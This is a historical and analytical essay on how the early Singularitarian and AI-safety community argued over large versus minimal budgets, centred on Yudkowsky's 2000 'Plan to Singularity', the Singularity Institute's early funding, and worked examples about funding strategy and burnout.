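# Large or minimal budgets for shaping humanity's long-term future: the argument in the early AI-safety community

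## The people who wanted to fund a Singularity, 1999–2002

The early AI-safety community took shape on a handful of email lists around the year 2000. Some of its members wanted to alter the future of the human species but had hardly any money, and they disagreed over whether a few volunteers could attempt this or whether it needed a well-funded organisation almost from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a well-funded organisation in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He was twenty, had no degree, and had written some 400 kilobytes of strategy for creating a machine more intelligent than any person. He called an attempt with volunteers alone a "shoestring operation" and did not expect one to succeed. Within the year he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its supporters and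 critics argued about budgets for years, at first over thousands of dollars and eventually over millions.

### The lists, and what they meant by a Singularity

Most of them knew each other from the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, started in the 1990s. Transhumanists think that people can and should use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the announcement of a browsable archive, names members including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, the best-known writer on nanotechnology. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to push every technology ahead as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the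 way.

They took the word "Singularity" from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. At a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Extropians discussed this for two weeks in September 1998, and Vinge took part. The selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) open with the question of whether people could understand such minds at all.

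Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly. In the Plan, the Singularity is the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. That makes it an event people could bring about, and therefore one they could schedule and budget for. Those who wanted to bring it about called themselves Singularitarians.

The method he proposed was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, with each improved version designing the next until it passes human ability. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in fields from game-playing to circuit design. The plan depended heavily on each improvement leading to further ones. When another list member suggested that self-improvement could proceed at any pace, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that it had to be "runaway",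 because otherwise even a human-level machine would take eight centuries of programming. On this view, funders have to pay only for the seed, not for the finished mind, and it is hard to see how the project could have looked affordable to people on an email list without that assumption.

A second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), opened on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky had ranked future technologies by how alarming newcomers found them, and he explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's shock level measured what no longer shocked them. Someone at level two could contemplate exploring the galaxy without alarm. One early participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 was the place to talk coherently about the most shocking material, and that artificial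 general intelligence was the big topic.

### The appeal of March 1999

On 23 March 1999, nine months before he published the Plan, Yudkowsky (1999) sent the Extropians *NOW: What needs doing*, a list of urgent tasks. A foundation was at the top. "A few $M in seed money" would give it a fairly respectable front. It could then hire him, or somebody else competent, to finish his design for a seed AI or, more likely, to spend two years building the infrastructure for one. It could also hire a second person to ask Silicon Valley's technology millionaires for more money, and set up a website to recruit "the Manhattan-Project-like number of programmers needed".

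The website was for open-source development, in which outside programmers contribute to code that anyone may read and change. The seed money would therefore go mostly toward attracting more money and people. Yudkowsky did not propose using it to hire a workforce on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which a few million dollars would not pay for. He also asked the list's wealthier readers to post, anonymously and through a member they trusted, what they might fund and to what order of magnitude.

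Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied on 29 March that he had made a similar appeal almost three years earlier and got no response. "Extropianism isn't about making money," he added. He then turned to the rest of the discussion and became much ruder.

Yudkowsky had told the list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic estimate for a seed AI was 2020, and he expected a "nanowar", fought with nanotechnological weapons, before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule, the AI might arrive in 2006, but the earliest date for the war was 2003. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, concluded that it was sensible to leave the planet, perhaps for a basic colony on Mars. Burkhead quoted both men and replied that they had "no idea how bizarre this discussion appears to an outsider". He said they were as out of touch with reality as the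 Scientologists, maybe more, and too deep in "fantasyland" to have any effect on the physical world.

Burkhead aimed this at the nanowar dates and the Mars colony, not at the request for money itself. But the fundraiser Yudkowsky wanted to send around Silicon Valley would have had to explain why the money was so urgent, and Burkhead found that explanation bizarre.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He gave up the Mars colony, which he thought ludicrously expensive, and agreed that Extropianism was not about making money. But he said that Singularitarianism was, at least for the moment, because reaching the Singularity took time, brains and money, and "we have less money than time and brains". He stood by his estimates, saying that everyone grants a 1% chance that the Earth will be destroyed and asking why it should not be 10%, 70% or 95%. No "mysterious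 protective field", he argued, shields humanity from its own mistakes.

This seems to me-less a defence of the numbers than of the right to have them.

The reply shows that nobody can set the chance of catastrophe at zero, but Burkhead had not claimed it was zero. It gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 70% to one of 1%, and 2015 has since passed without a nanowar. Burkhead had also found a lack of "calibration", meaning checking one's ideas against how technology and economies have behaved so far, and he got no answer on that point.

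In April, Yudkowsky opened a restricted list for Singularitarians, partly because of a long-running complaint that nobody talking on the Extropians list had the resources to do anything. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped to bring poor enthusiasts together with "vaguely altruistic" internet tycoons. He would vet applicants strictly for intelligence and manners, but because the movement was "oversupplied with brains relative to money", he would relax the standard of dedication enough to admit any millionaire who thought they might be interested.

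### Why the Plan was in a hurry

The nanowar dates set the Plan's timetable. Nanotechnology here has Drexler's meaning of machines that build things molecule by molecule. The key invention would be the assembler, a general-purpose device for such building. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected nearly everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, which would leave governments very little time to adapt.

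Yudkowsky expected them to adapt badly. He argued in the Plan that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack these limitations. He expected powerful organisations to race to develop the military uses, keep everyone else out, and immediately resort to blackmail or attack. He thought this would probably kill most of the Earth's population, with a significant chance that no one would survive. He admitted that he found it difficult to visualise exactly how the descent into chaos would happen.

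To find the deadline, he dated each technology in "CRNS time", short for "current rate, no Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no other technology on his list came first. For nanotechnology, he began with a forecast of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler, adjusted the midpoint to 2012, and then moved it to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He dated AI to 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, to 2040.

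Left alone, AI would lose the race by about ten years. But AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, whereas he thought it basically impossible to speed up uploading enough. So the Plan's target was a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005.

These are guesses based on other guesses, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. His own 95% range for nanotechnology ran from 2002 to 2020, he didn't explain where most of the figures came from, and he allowed that progress might well turn out slower. He argued that one could not count on having until 2020. His case for a large budget also depended heavily on the deadline, so anyone who doubted the nanowar had much less reason to accept the budget. He wrote that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time, but he wanted a stronger operation because time was probably short.

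Den Otter doubted it. He thought Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underrated the danger from superhuman minds. He described the contrast as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys." He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become such a mind himself. That motive was selfish, but someone without it could still worry about handing the world to an unpredictable machine. In the Plan, Yudkowsky replied to people who were particular about the kind of Singularity they got that humanity was in no position to be picky.

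### The institute and its first patrons

Yudkowsky (2000) announced the finished document to the Extropians on New Year's Day in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, which gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". Two days later, in *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied to John Grigg, a list member who had called it a tremendous plan and hoped that people would get behind it.

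Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, knew Yudkowsky from the Extropians list. On 27 July 2000 he, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had pictured grants from private foundations at first and a following among Silicon Valley millionaires later, but the money came from one couple, the Atkinses.

By his own account, the institute's founding made much of the Plan obsolete. He dropped the open-source scheme and the AI industry expected to grow around it, and now intended a private research team to build the seed AI in three stages. He changed course partly because he now hoped that a better understanding of seed AI might let the institute manage with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

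The institute still aimed to build an AI soon. On its tax forms, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. A later satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces the institute's web page of October 2000. The staff guessed there that their AI would surpass human beings "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding, and said plainly that an AI of their own design would be friendly.

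Some supporters were already putting a dollar value on hastening the Singularity. In an Extropians thread that Atkins joined that October, one member estimated that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity four days closer, giving it ten dollars would do as much good as saving six lives, and doubted that the Red Cross could match that. Another member, signing as samantha, hoped this was a joke. She wrote that it was not at all clear that reaching the Singularity would save lives rather than destroy them, and that the work had to be much broader than a race.

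*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) considered the danger more carefully. It set out design features meant to make an AI benevolent and treated it as an open question whether a given AI would be helpful or hostile, but it was still guidance for people who meant to build one. That spring the institute gained tax-exempt status and began taking donations from the public. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. AI safety in its current sense, the study of how to keep advanced systems from doing harm whoever builds them, came later, after Yudkowsky had rejected much of what he believed in 2000.

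The patronage lasted a little over two years. In November 2002 Brian Atkins told the lists that a long series of personal financial problems had forced him and Sabine to end their material support for the institute. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they still believed in the cause. The institute's main fund was safe, but Yudkowsky's research fellowship lost its funding, which had been small. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, put the stipend at $24,000 a year, plus rent-free housing on property the Atkinses owned, and thought $32,000 would match the old arrangement. Another donor had covered four months. After that Yudkowsky would live on his savings, and if those ran low he would look for a job that left him some energy for research, which he said he would count as failure.

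He wrote that most big foundations had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and left decisions to committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". A small foundation run by one or two founders who could decide quickly would be better, but he thought the most likely funder was another private individual like Brian Atkins.

Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing Extropian, thought the trouble lay partly with Yudkowsky. In *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), Finney advised him to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with the goals he had set, and write down new goals for the next twelve to twenty-four months, because any funder would want to see this. He also told Yudkowsky to go to school and get a degree. Finney said that credentials, sadly, often counted for more than ideas,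 and that Drexler had had to get a degree too. Yudkowsky quotes the advice in *The nature of academia* (2002), where Finney concedes that he had given it before and that Yudkowsky had turned it down.

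## The case for a well-funded organisation

In late 2002, Yudkowsky was trying to replace a $24,000 stipend. The Plan, which he had written almost three years earlier, described versions of the institute costing anything from a thousand dollars to a billion. He told readers that they were trying to alter the fate of the human species, and that "trying to do it on a shoestring is silly". By a shoestring operation he meant one that makes up for missing money with willpower. The remark closes a discussion of grants and donations, but the argument behind it runs through several parts of the document and is more careful than the remark suggests.

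### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as a list. Assembled from what he wrote about the institute, its growth and its funding, it goes roughly like this:

1. A smarter-than-human intelligence could prevent a catastrophe that is otherwise likely, so a donation towards creating one does more good than a donation elsewhere.
2. There is a deadline. Military nanotechnology will probably arrive around 2010, and the AI has to come first.
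3. A couple of dozen people could probably finish the work eventually, but perhaps not by the deadline.
4. Full-time staff work faster than part-time volunteers, and a larger, better-equipped staff works faster still.
5. The last step, running the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers, probably costs a great deal however long the earlier steps take.
6. Rich people and foundations can supply money on this scale, but they need an organisation to give it to.
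7. So the project should in time become a well-funded organisation.

He stated most of these premises outright, but not the second half of the fourth, that additional money keeps speeding up the work as the budget grows. He claimed only that the tasks would go faster, "all else being equal", with people working on them full-time, and he assumed the rest when he described what larger budgets would do. The sixth premise was partly a hope, since he had no large donor when he wrote it.

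Yudkowsky conceded that the project could get through its first stages on very little money if it had to, and that doing so might even bring credibility and publicity. But he didn't think an underfunded operation could realistically get through the middle and final stages. Someone who wanted to begin with a website and three volunteers therefore disagreed with him only if they thought the project could also finish that way.

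### What each level of money would buy

In the Plan, the institute's growth depends more on money than on dates or results. Yudkowsky expected the institute to move up a level whenever the funds for that level appeared. From what he knew of history, their appearance was "usually random chance". The institute should also skip any level it could. If Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape, offered ten million dollars, it should become a ten-million-dollar institute as fast as anyone could organise one.

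Among his projects, Flare was a new programming language for the AI work, Aicore was the open-source AI architecture, and Elisson was the late-stage project that would produce the seed AI.

| Level | Rough cost | What the money would buy | Premises and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton institute | $1,000–12,000 | Legal work for nonprofit status, and a board of directors; the institute could then accept donations and apply for grants | Probably no office; perhaps a small website that volunteers put up |
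| One or two projects | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore; volunteers do the rest | Staff might work at home on computers the institute buys; a professional-looking website |
| Development teams | About $10 million | Full-time teams, professional writers, at least one paid evangelist to recruit volunteers and corporate users, conventions, perhaps a minimal Elisson | Central offices, with a secretary and an accountant if needed |
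| Rapid development and mass outreach | About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Elisson in full, research in cognitive science, large-scale publicity, side projects, attempts to influence government hearings | Offices in Silicon Valley, a small nanotechnology laboratory, possibly a supercomputer |

Yudkowsky called these figures "guesstimates, even with respect to the order of magnitude", and asked readers who knew better to correct him. He had looked online for histories showing what it costs to run a nonprofit of a given size, and was amazed at how hard they were to find. His only point of comparison was the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff in 1999. This comparison gives some support to the second row, but very little to the third and none to the fourth, where the highest estimate is ten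 times the lowest.

It is also hard to tell whether the sums are yearly budgets or totals. The Foresight figure is one year's spending, whereas Andreessen's hypothetical ten million dollars is a single gift, which would last only one year at an institute that spent ten million dollars annually.

He was not worried about exactly how the institute would spend a very large sum. If it received a hundred million dollars or more tomorrow, he reasoned, the legal formalities alone would take long enough for it to decide. He also doubted that the institute would ever run out of uses for money.

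Yudkowsky wanted much smaller sums at first. When he announced the Plan to the Extropians, he said it included an estimate of the cost of getting started, and the lowest estimate was nothing. He knew of at least three potential part-time volunteers, so development could begin at once, though it would be "pretty slow" and his own help would soon become very part-time unless somebody paid him. With around $30,000, he could launch the project and hope for more money, going back to part-time work if none came. His best guess for a proper start was about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. He called this a figure for "sticking it through", in contrast to launching the project into the air and praying.

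That money would support two programmers. If $300,000 had to cover everything for three years, including equipment and overheads, it came to $50,000 per programmer per year. In March 1999 he had asked for a few million. By January 2000 his opening request was perhaps a tenth of that, and he had moved the millions to the later stages.

He anticipated the complaint that two paid programmers would at first achieve little more than a few volunteers. He answered with a rule he used throughout the Plan: "Before you can create X, you have to create the potential for X." Unlike the volunteers, an institute with nonprofit status could receive grants and donations, keep development going continuously and absorb new people if they came. So the first $100,000 was mostly for making the project capable of using the next million. He thought two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity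 anyway.

### From grand goals to grand budgets

Yudkowsky gave a different argument for the slogan. He wrote, "Our ideas are on the grand scale, our goals are on the grand scale," and concluded there was no reason to think small.

The size of an effect need not be proportional to its cost. A dropped match can burn down a city, and a government can spend billions on a programme that changes very little. Linux, the free operating system that Yudkowsky repeatedly used as a model, began as one student's project and had an industry around it by the time he was writing. His own proposal is a better counterexample, because a seed AI is supposed to do most of the work of making itself superhuman. Anyone who believes in that mechanism has an unusually good reason to expect an enormous effect from a modest budget.

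He therefore needed separate premises about the work's cost and deadline to argue from the goal to the budget.

Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project to develop with a realistic level of funding, and that a team working alone would exhaust its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. He responded by giving the architecture away instead of asking for an unrealistic level of funding, so that outside programmers would improve it for free and companies would pay for their own improvements. Taken by itself, the high cost of the work supports open-source development at least as well as it supports a billion-dollar institute. He expected to need large sums mainly for supercomputer time, and even at the ten-million-dollar level he was content to "worry about obtaining supercomputer time when that becomes an issue".

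The case for a large budget depends much more on the deadline. In the Plan, more money mainly speeds up development, which matters because the institute has to finish before a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky thought that with ten million dollars the institute could take Flare and Aicore as far as it needed to, "given indefinite time". He had already said that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity on the same condition. With a hundred million dollars or more, he thought the institute should "definitely" get there, and the condition about time would no longer apply because development wouldn't have to wait for funds. Even then, he wrote only that it "may" beat the war.

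In a March 1999 message to the Extropians, which the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces, he wrote that from an altruistic point of view he did not care whether the Singularity came "now or in ten thousand years". He was in a rush because each year of delay gave humanity another chance to wipe itself out. So a reader who completely shared his goal but expected no nanotechnological weapons before 2060 could have very little reason to prefer an institute with a hundred million dollars to one with ten.

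The case for a large budget also depends on when the war comes. On Yudkowsky's dates, money has to bring the AI forward by ten years, from 2020 to 2010. If the war came in 2003, the earliest date he had considered possible, it is hard to see how any budget raised in 2000 could have helped. If it came after 2020, his own forecast had the AI arriving first without him. A large budget changes the outcome only if the war comes between those dates and the money saves enough years for the AI to arrive before it.

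Yudkowsky didn't estimate how many years a hundred million dollars would save. He wrote that AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, which is plausible for programming and testing. He was more pessimistic about fundamental breakthroughs, which he thought hard work alone rarely produces. They take "genius or a lucky experiment", and an institute can't guarantee either by 2010. He treated the rest as a matter of resources because he believed he already had the necessary ideas. He expected to laugh at them in five years, but he didn't think any fundamental research problem still stood in the way.

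On his personal website, Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". More programmers in 2000 might have finished Aicore sooner, but its inventor would still have stopped believing in the design. The money could have paid for researchers who noticed the mistakes earlier, though the Plan's first salaries were for programming.

Part of the largest budget would have gone to projects that didn't speed up the AI. The best example is the survival station, a settlement in space where part of humanity could live through a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky wanted to design such stations in advance, so that people could launch them soon after the technology to build them existed, as insurance in case nanotechnology arrived before the AI. He thought that a small institute might at most pay for a paper on the subject, while one with the largest budget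 could fund the design work. A bigger budget would therefore be useful even if it didn't bring the AI any sooner, although this argument too depends on taking the risk of such a war seriously.

### One very rich donor

Yudkowsky cared about where the money came from as well as the amount. He called a resource "optimable" if the institute could spend it on whatever would do the most good at the time. By this test, a dollar from a friendly millionaire was worth more than one from a foundation.

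Foundations usually fund particular projects that fit their charters and rarely cover general running costs, so an institute that lives on their grants will tend to do the work they like. Yudkowsky was willing to accept this up to a point. He had some questions in cognitive science that might help with building an AI, and he would take a foundation's money to answer them even if other work mattered more. He also wanted eventually to build an AI that could teach children mathematics, "real, fun mathematics", and he thought many more foundations would fund this than would fund Aicore. But starting with the teacher would divert research talent, delay the first release and make failure considerably more likely, so he kept it as a last resort.

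Even so, he thought foundations might be the best source of funding in the early stages. They exist to give money away, and they publish their criteria. He wondered whether volunteers could write grant proposals collectively, as open-source programmers write code, using earlier proposals as models. He wasn't sure whether this was feasible or whether grant-writing would need someone full-time.

Membership fees did not appeal to Yudkowsky. He thought older groups such as the Extropy Institute had perhaps needed them to pay for a newsletter, but a mailing list cost nothing, and no reasonable fee could pay for changing the world. A fee would also be a barrier to people who might otherwise join. He did want a way to accept small gifts, and he liked the idea of telling a donor that their money had gone towards a particular computer, but he wasn't counting on such gifts. He wrote that even institutions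 that actively seek small donations typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors.

Yudkowsky rejected venture capital, although it could have supplied large sums. He argued that building a company takes years, and that by the time it had gone public and the founders could start on the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". An investor would also want to own the architecture. The project would then have ten full-time developers, when it might have had one and a thousand volunteers, which he thought was "probably a net loss". He also doubted that any venture capitalist would accept a business whose purpose was to end the human condition, whatever the projected return.

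This qualifies the slogan, because he preferred a project with one salary to one with ten when the more expensive project came with a condition that would slow the work down. He also saw a place for companies alongside the institute. One, which he called "Crimson Headgear Inc.", would sell discs and technical support for the free Flare software and might make some Singularitarians rich enough to be more useful. It couldn't start until people were using Flare, so it couldn't help with the first $100,000.

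That left wealthy individuals, who can pay for anything they like, including rent and salaries. Yudkowsky thought that only they could take the institute to its top level. He most wanted to find one or more donors rich enough that the institute could stop worrying about money. He also hoped for a "Silicon Crusade", in which the Singularity became every technology millionaire's favourite charity.

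By the time Yudkowsky published the Plan, he had given up the idea of approaching rich supporters directly, because most of the people he needed had adopted a "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you policy" to protect their sanity. A rich supporter would have to come across an article, become interested and get in touch. As a rule of thumb, Yudkowsky reckoned that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one person who would help in the early stages, or about a tenth as many if the readers were already comfortable with advanced technology. Finding a rich supporter would take many more readers, because very few helpers would be millionaires.

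Relying on one donor also risks losing all funding at once. This happened to the research fellowship in 2002, when the Atkinses ran into financial trouble. A hundred people giving $320 a year would have covered the $32,000 that Yudkowsky then needed, and they would have been unlikely to all run out of money at the same time. However, he had asked for "at least one" donor and a fortune large enough to end worries about funding, and the Atkinses' fortune turned out to be too small. He also worried that funders might sit on the board and lose their nerve when the time came to run the AI.

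### Planning on money that may never come

Yudkowsky himself raised the strongest objection to the case for a well-funded organisation. He wanted a plan that didn't depend on improbable events, and finding a very rich backer for a seed AI was fairly improbable. He wrote that relying on adequate funding perhaps "makes the plan more fragile than a shoestring operation".

One of his two answers was that an event that is unlikely in any single case can still happen at least once if there are enough cases, and he used finding a funder as his example. If each of a hundred millionaires has a 1% chance of saying yes, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But their decisions may not be independent. If most of them found the nanowar story as bizarre as Burkhead did, they would refuse for the same reason, and asking a hundred would be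 little better than asking one.

He also answered that if they could change the course of an industry and build a mind, they "probably won't be doing it on a shoestring", unless romantic ideas about heroism or their own low expectations kept their budget small. He added that if only inadequate funding was available in the early stages, they would have to get by on it.

An example with probabilities invented here for illustration helps show what this commits Yudkowsky to. Suppose that a project which refuses to start without large funding has a 10% chance of getting it, and a 30% chance of succeeding if it does. Suppose that a small project has a 90% chance of getting started, and then a 2% chance of succeeding if it stays small. Suppose also that a small project which tries to grow has a 10% chance of attracting large funding later, and that the money is as useful then as at the start.

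| Strategy | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out for large funding | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Start small and stay small | 0.9 × 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Start small and try to grow | 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) | 0.043 |

The slogan suggests a comparison between holding out for large funding and staying small, and here holding out is better. Starting small and trying to grow is better than either, because it keeps the chance of large funding and leaves something to fall back on if the funding never comes.

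The order of the first two options is easy to reverse, and nobody in 2000 could have estimated the chances of success precisely enough to settle it. Staying small comes out ahead of holding out if the small project's chance of success is above about 3.3%, instead of the assumed 2%, or if large funding gives less than an 18% chance, instead of the assumed 30%.

Starting small and growing has a firmer lead, but it can lose to holding out in several ways:

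- A small start might put donors off. If it cuts the chance of later large funding from 10% to below about 4.8%, holding out is better. An amateurish website full of nanowar dates could conceivably do this. Yudkowsky expected the opposite, that a working institute would bring credibility, and a millionaire who has to make the first call does need somebody to ring.
- The small project might collapse early. Holding out wins if the chance of getting going is below 62.5% instead of 90%.
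- Holding out might work better than assumed. It comes out ahead if a project that insists on large funding has more than about a 14.4% chance of getting it.
- The money might arrive too late. If large funding that comes after a small start gives less than about a 15% chance of success, against 30% for money at the outset, holding out wins again. The catch is that a project holding out for a donor is losing time too, and has nothing to show for it.

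The advantage of raising more money also depends on the deadline. If the small project could take as long as it liked, and its chance of success rose from 2% to 20% as a result, staying small would give 0.18 and growing would give 0.189, so almost all of that advantage would disappear. Holding out would still give 0.03.

These numbers also support part of Yudkowsky's second answer. Under the growing strategy, 0.027 of the 0.043 comes from cases where large funding eventually arrives, so more than 60% of the successes are well funded, although all of them began small. He could be right that a successful project will probably have plenty of money by the end, but it would still be a mistake to wait for the money before starting. His worry about low expectations also fits the numbers. A project whose members never plan to be more than a few volunteers has no chance of growing, which makes the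 third row of the table the same as the second.

Yudkowsky described the same general method in an appendix to the Plan, where he suggested multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and choosing the action with the highest total. He admitted that he had never done the arithmetic. He thought it enough to get the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude, and if small changes in the assumptions altered the advice, he considered this the wrong method for the decision. The best strategy in the table is only about 2.4 times as good as the worst, so by his standard the figures give little reason to prefer one strategy over another.

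Whatever the exact figures, trying to grow is better than staying small as long as there is some chance of growth, the attempt doesn't damage the small project, and a well-funded project is more likely to succeed than a poor one. This is a good argument for seeking money but not for doing nothing until it arrives, and despite the slogan, Yudkowsky didn't wait. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute he co-founded seven months after publishing the Plan started small, funded only by individual donors. In July 2001 it formally began developing Flare, one of the two projects he had wanted the first $100,000 to support, and it cancelled Flare in 2003.

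## Effort, pay and burnout on a small budget

Most of the argument for a large budget depended on expecting a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky also had a reason for disliking small budgets that applies whether or not such a war sets a deadline. An organisation that can't afford to hire enough people has to get more work out of the ones it has, and eventually they burn out.

### Solid and shoestring operations

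Yudkowsky made this case in a part of the Plan called "Building a solid operation". A solid operation has enough resources for the problems its planners expect, so it doesn't routinely rely on extraordinary effort. A shoestring operation runs on willpower, so people must make an extraordinary effort just to get through an ordinary day. If something unexpected goes wrong, there is no spare money, time or effort to absorb the problem. Such operations also have "a nasty habit of burning people out, especially programmers".

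He pictured effort as a bell curve running from "hardly trying" to "supreme effort". At the midpoint, people use willpower no faster than the mind replaces it. A plan that assumes 50% output is solid, one that assumes 90% is shoestring, and one that assumes 100% is unworkable.

It isn't entirely clear what these are percentages of, but the simplest reading is a share of the most a person could do. If the maximum is an 80-hour week, a solid plan needs 40 hours a week from everybody, as in an ordinary job, and a shoestring plan needs 72. Since Yudkowsky was describing a bell curve, he may instead have meant positions on it. A plan at 90% would then require people to work all year at a level they would normally reach about one week in ten. On both readings, the shoestring plan depends on people doing every week what they can do occasionally.

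The rule applies to effort, not talent. Yudkowsky admitted that the Plan assumed extraordinary brilliance in places, which he thought anyone trying to build a mind would need. But he considered effort the one variable "entirely within the discretion of the planner", and he wanted to save extraordinary effort for unexpected problems. He also tried to remove other weak points. An earlier draft had the finished AI running on computers all over the internet, and he cut large, carefully polished parts of that draft when he saw how many things could go wrong.

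The planner has less discretion over effort than this suggests. To lower the effort a plan needs, a planner can hire more people, take longer or attempt less. Yudkowsky had no money for more people, thought that time was short and was not willing to attempt less. A planner with no deadline has much more choice. By these definitions, a minimal budget is a problem only when the task is too big for it. Two programmers on modest salaries could run a solid operation if they expected to take thirty years, while a hundred people trying to do the work of two hundred would be running a shoestring one.

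### How much slack is worth having

Yudkowsky said he liked to think about effort using this curve, but he didn't estimate how often a team with too little slack would get into trouble. An invented example can show how quickly the risk might rise.

Suppose every month brings an unexpected problem, such as an illness, a broken machine or a late grant, that takes extra effort to handle. Let 100 points of effort be the most the team can do in a month. Assume the extra effort follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points, so small problems are common and large ones are rare. The chance that a problem needs more than *x* points is then e^(−*x*/10). A team that plans to use 50 points has a bad month whenever a problem needs more than the 50 points it has left. If *q* is the chance of a bad month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^12.

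| Planned output | Slack | Chance of a bad month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 0.7% | 8% |
| 70% | 30 points | 5% | 46% |
| 90% | 10 points | 37% | 99.6% |
| 100% | none | 100% | 100% |

The team at 50% would go more than twelve years between bad months on average, and the team at 90% less than three months.

The solid team's safety depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the average problem takes 20 points, a team at 50% has an 8% chance of a bad month and a 64% chance of at least one in a year. The shoestring team is in trouble on almost any assumption, with an 83% chance of at least one bad month in a year even if the average problem takes only 5 points. So the example supports Yudkowsky's warning about 90% much better than it supports his recommendation of 50%.

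Slack also has a drawback, because a team at 90% does far more work whenever little goes wrong. Suppose a bad month produces nothing, but the team recovers completely by the next one. The solid team then averages 49.7 points of work a month and the shoestring team 56.9. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, since the shoestring team gets more done despite having four or five bad months a year. The best plan on these assumptions would be at about 78%, which averages 69 points.

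Burnout changes the result if a bad month also reduces the team's later work, because people are exhausted or somebody resigns. An extra loss of only 20 points, less than two weeks of the solid team's output, is enough to put the solid team level with the shoestring one. But for 50% to be the best plan of all, the team would have to lose about 1,400 points of later work for each bad month, which is more than two years of the solid team's output. A project with two programmers might lose that much if one of them left for good and nobody could replace him. An organisation with thirty staff probably wouldn't, and if it loses roughly another two months of work after a bad month, it should plan for about 70%.

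Treating the months as independent makes the small-budget team's prospects look better than they are. If people use willpower faster than they replace it, their reserves shrink even in months when nothing goes wrong, and after half a year they may no longer have ten points to spare. Unfinished work also piles up. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and take random lengths of time, a worker who is busy 50% of the time finishes the average job in twice the time the work itself takes, including the wait. At 90% it takes ten times as long, and at 100% the queue grows without limit, which fits Yudkowsky's word "unworkable".

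However, teams can often cope with a problem by postponing something, which needs no spare effort. A month's delay to the Flare programming language would have hurt nobody unless a nanotechnology war was really coming. How much slack a small nonprofit needs therefore depends on how often such organisations lose people after a difficult period and how long they take to recover.

### Heroes and volunteers

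Yudkowsky suspected that people choose to work on very small budgets partly because they admire such projects. He blamed romantic ideas about charity work, companies that start in garages, open-source projects led by college students, and heroic programmers. People who hold these ideas, he thought, feel that a founder with a solid plan and adequate funding might as well put on a business suit, and that nobody is "worthy" of saving the world without working 16-hour days. He was more impressed by someone who plans well enough not to need them. He wrote that "gratuitous heroism is great for scoring bonus points in mental fantasies", but he considered it the wrong attitude for people trying to save their planet.

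The famous garage startups are a biased sample, because the ones that failed didn't become famous. Still, a founder who works 16-hour days because no one will pay for a second programmer isn't being needlessly heroic. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to people who could have had more help and preferred to go without it.

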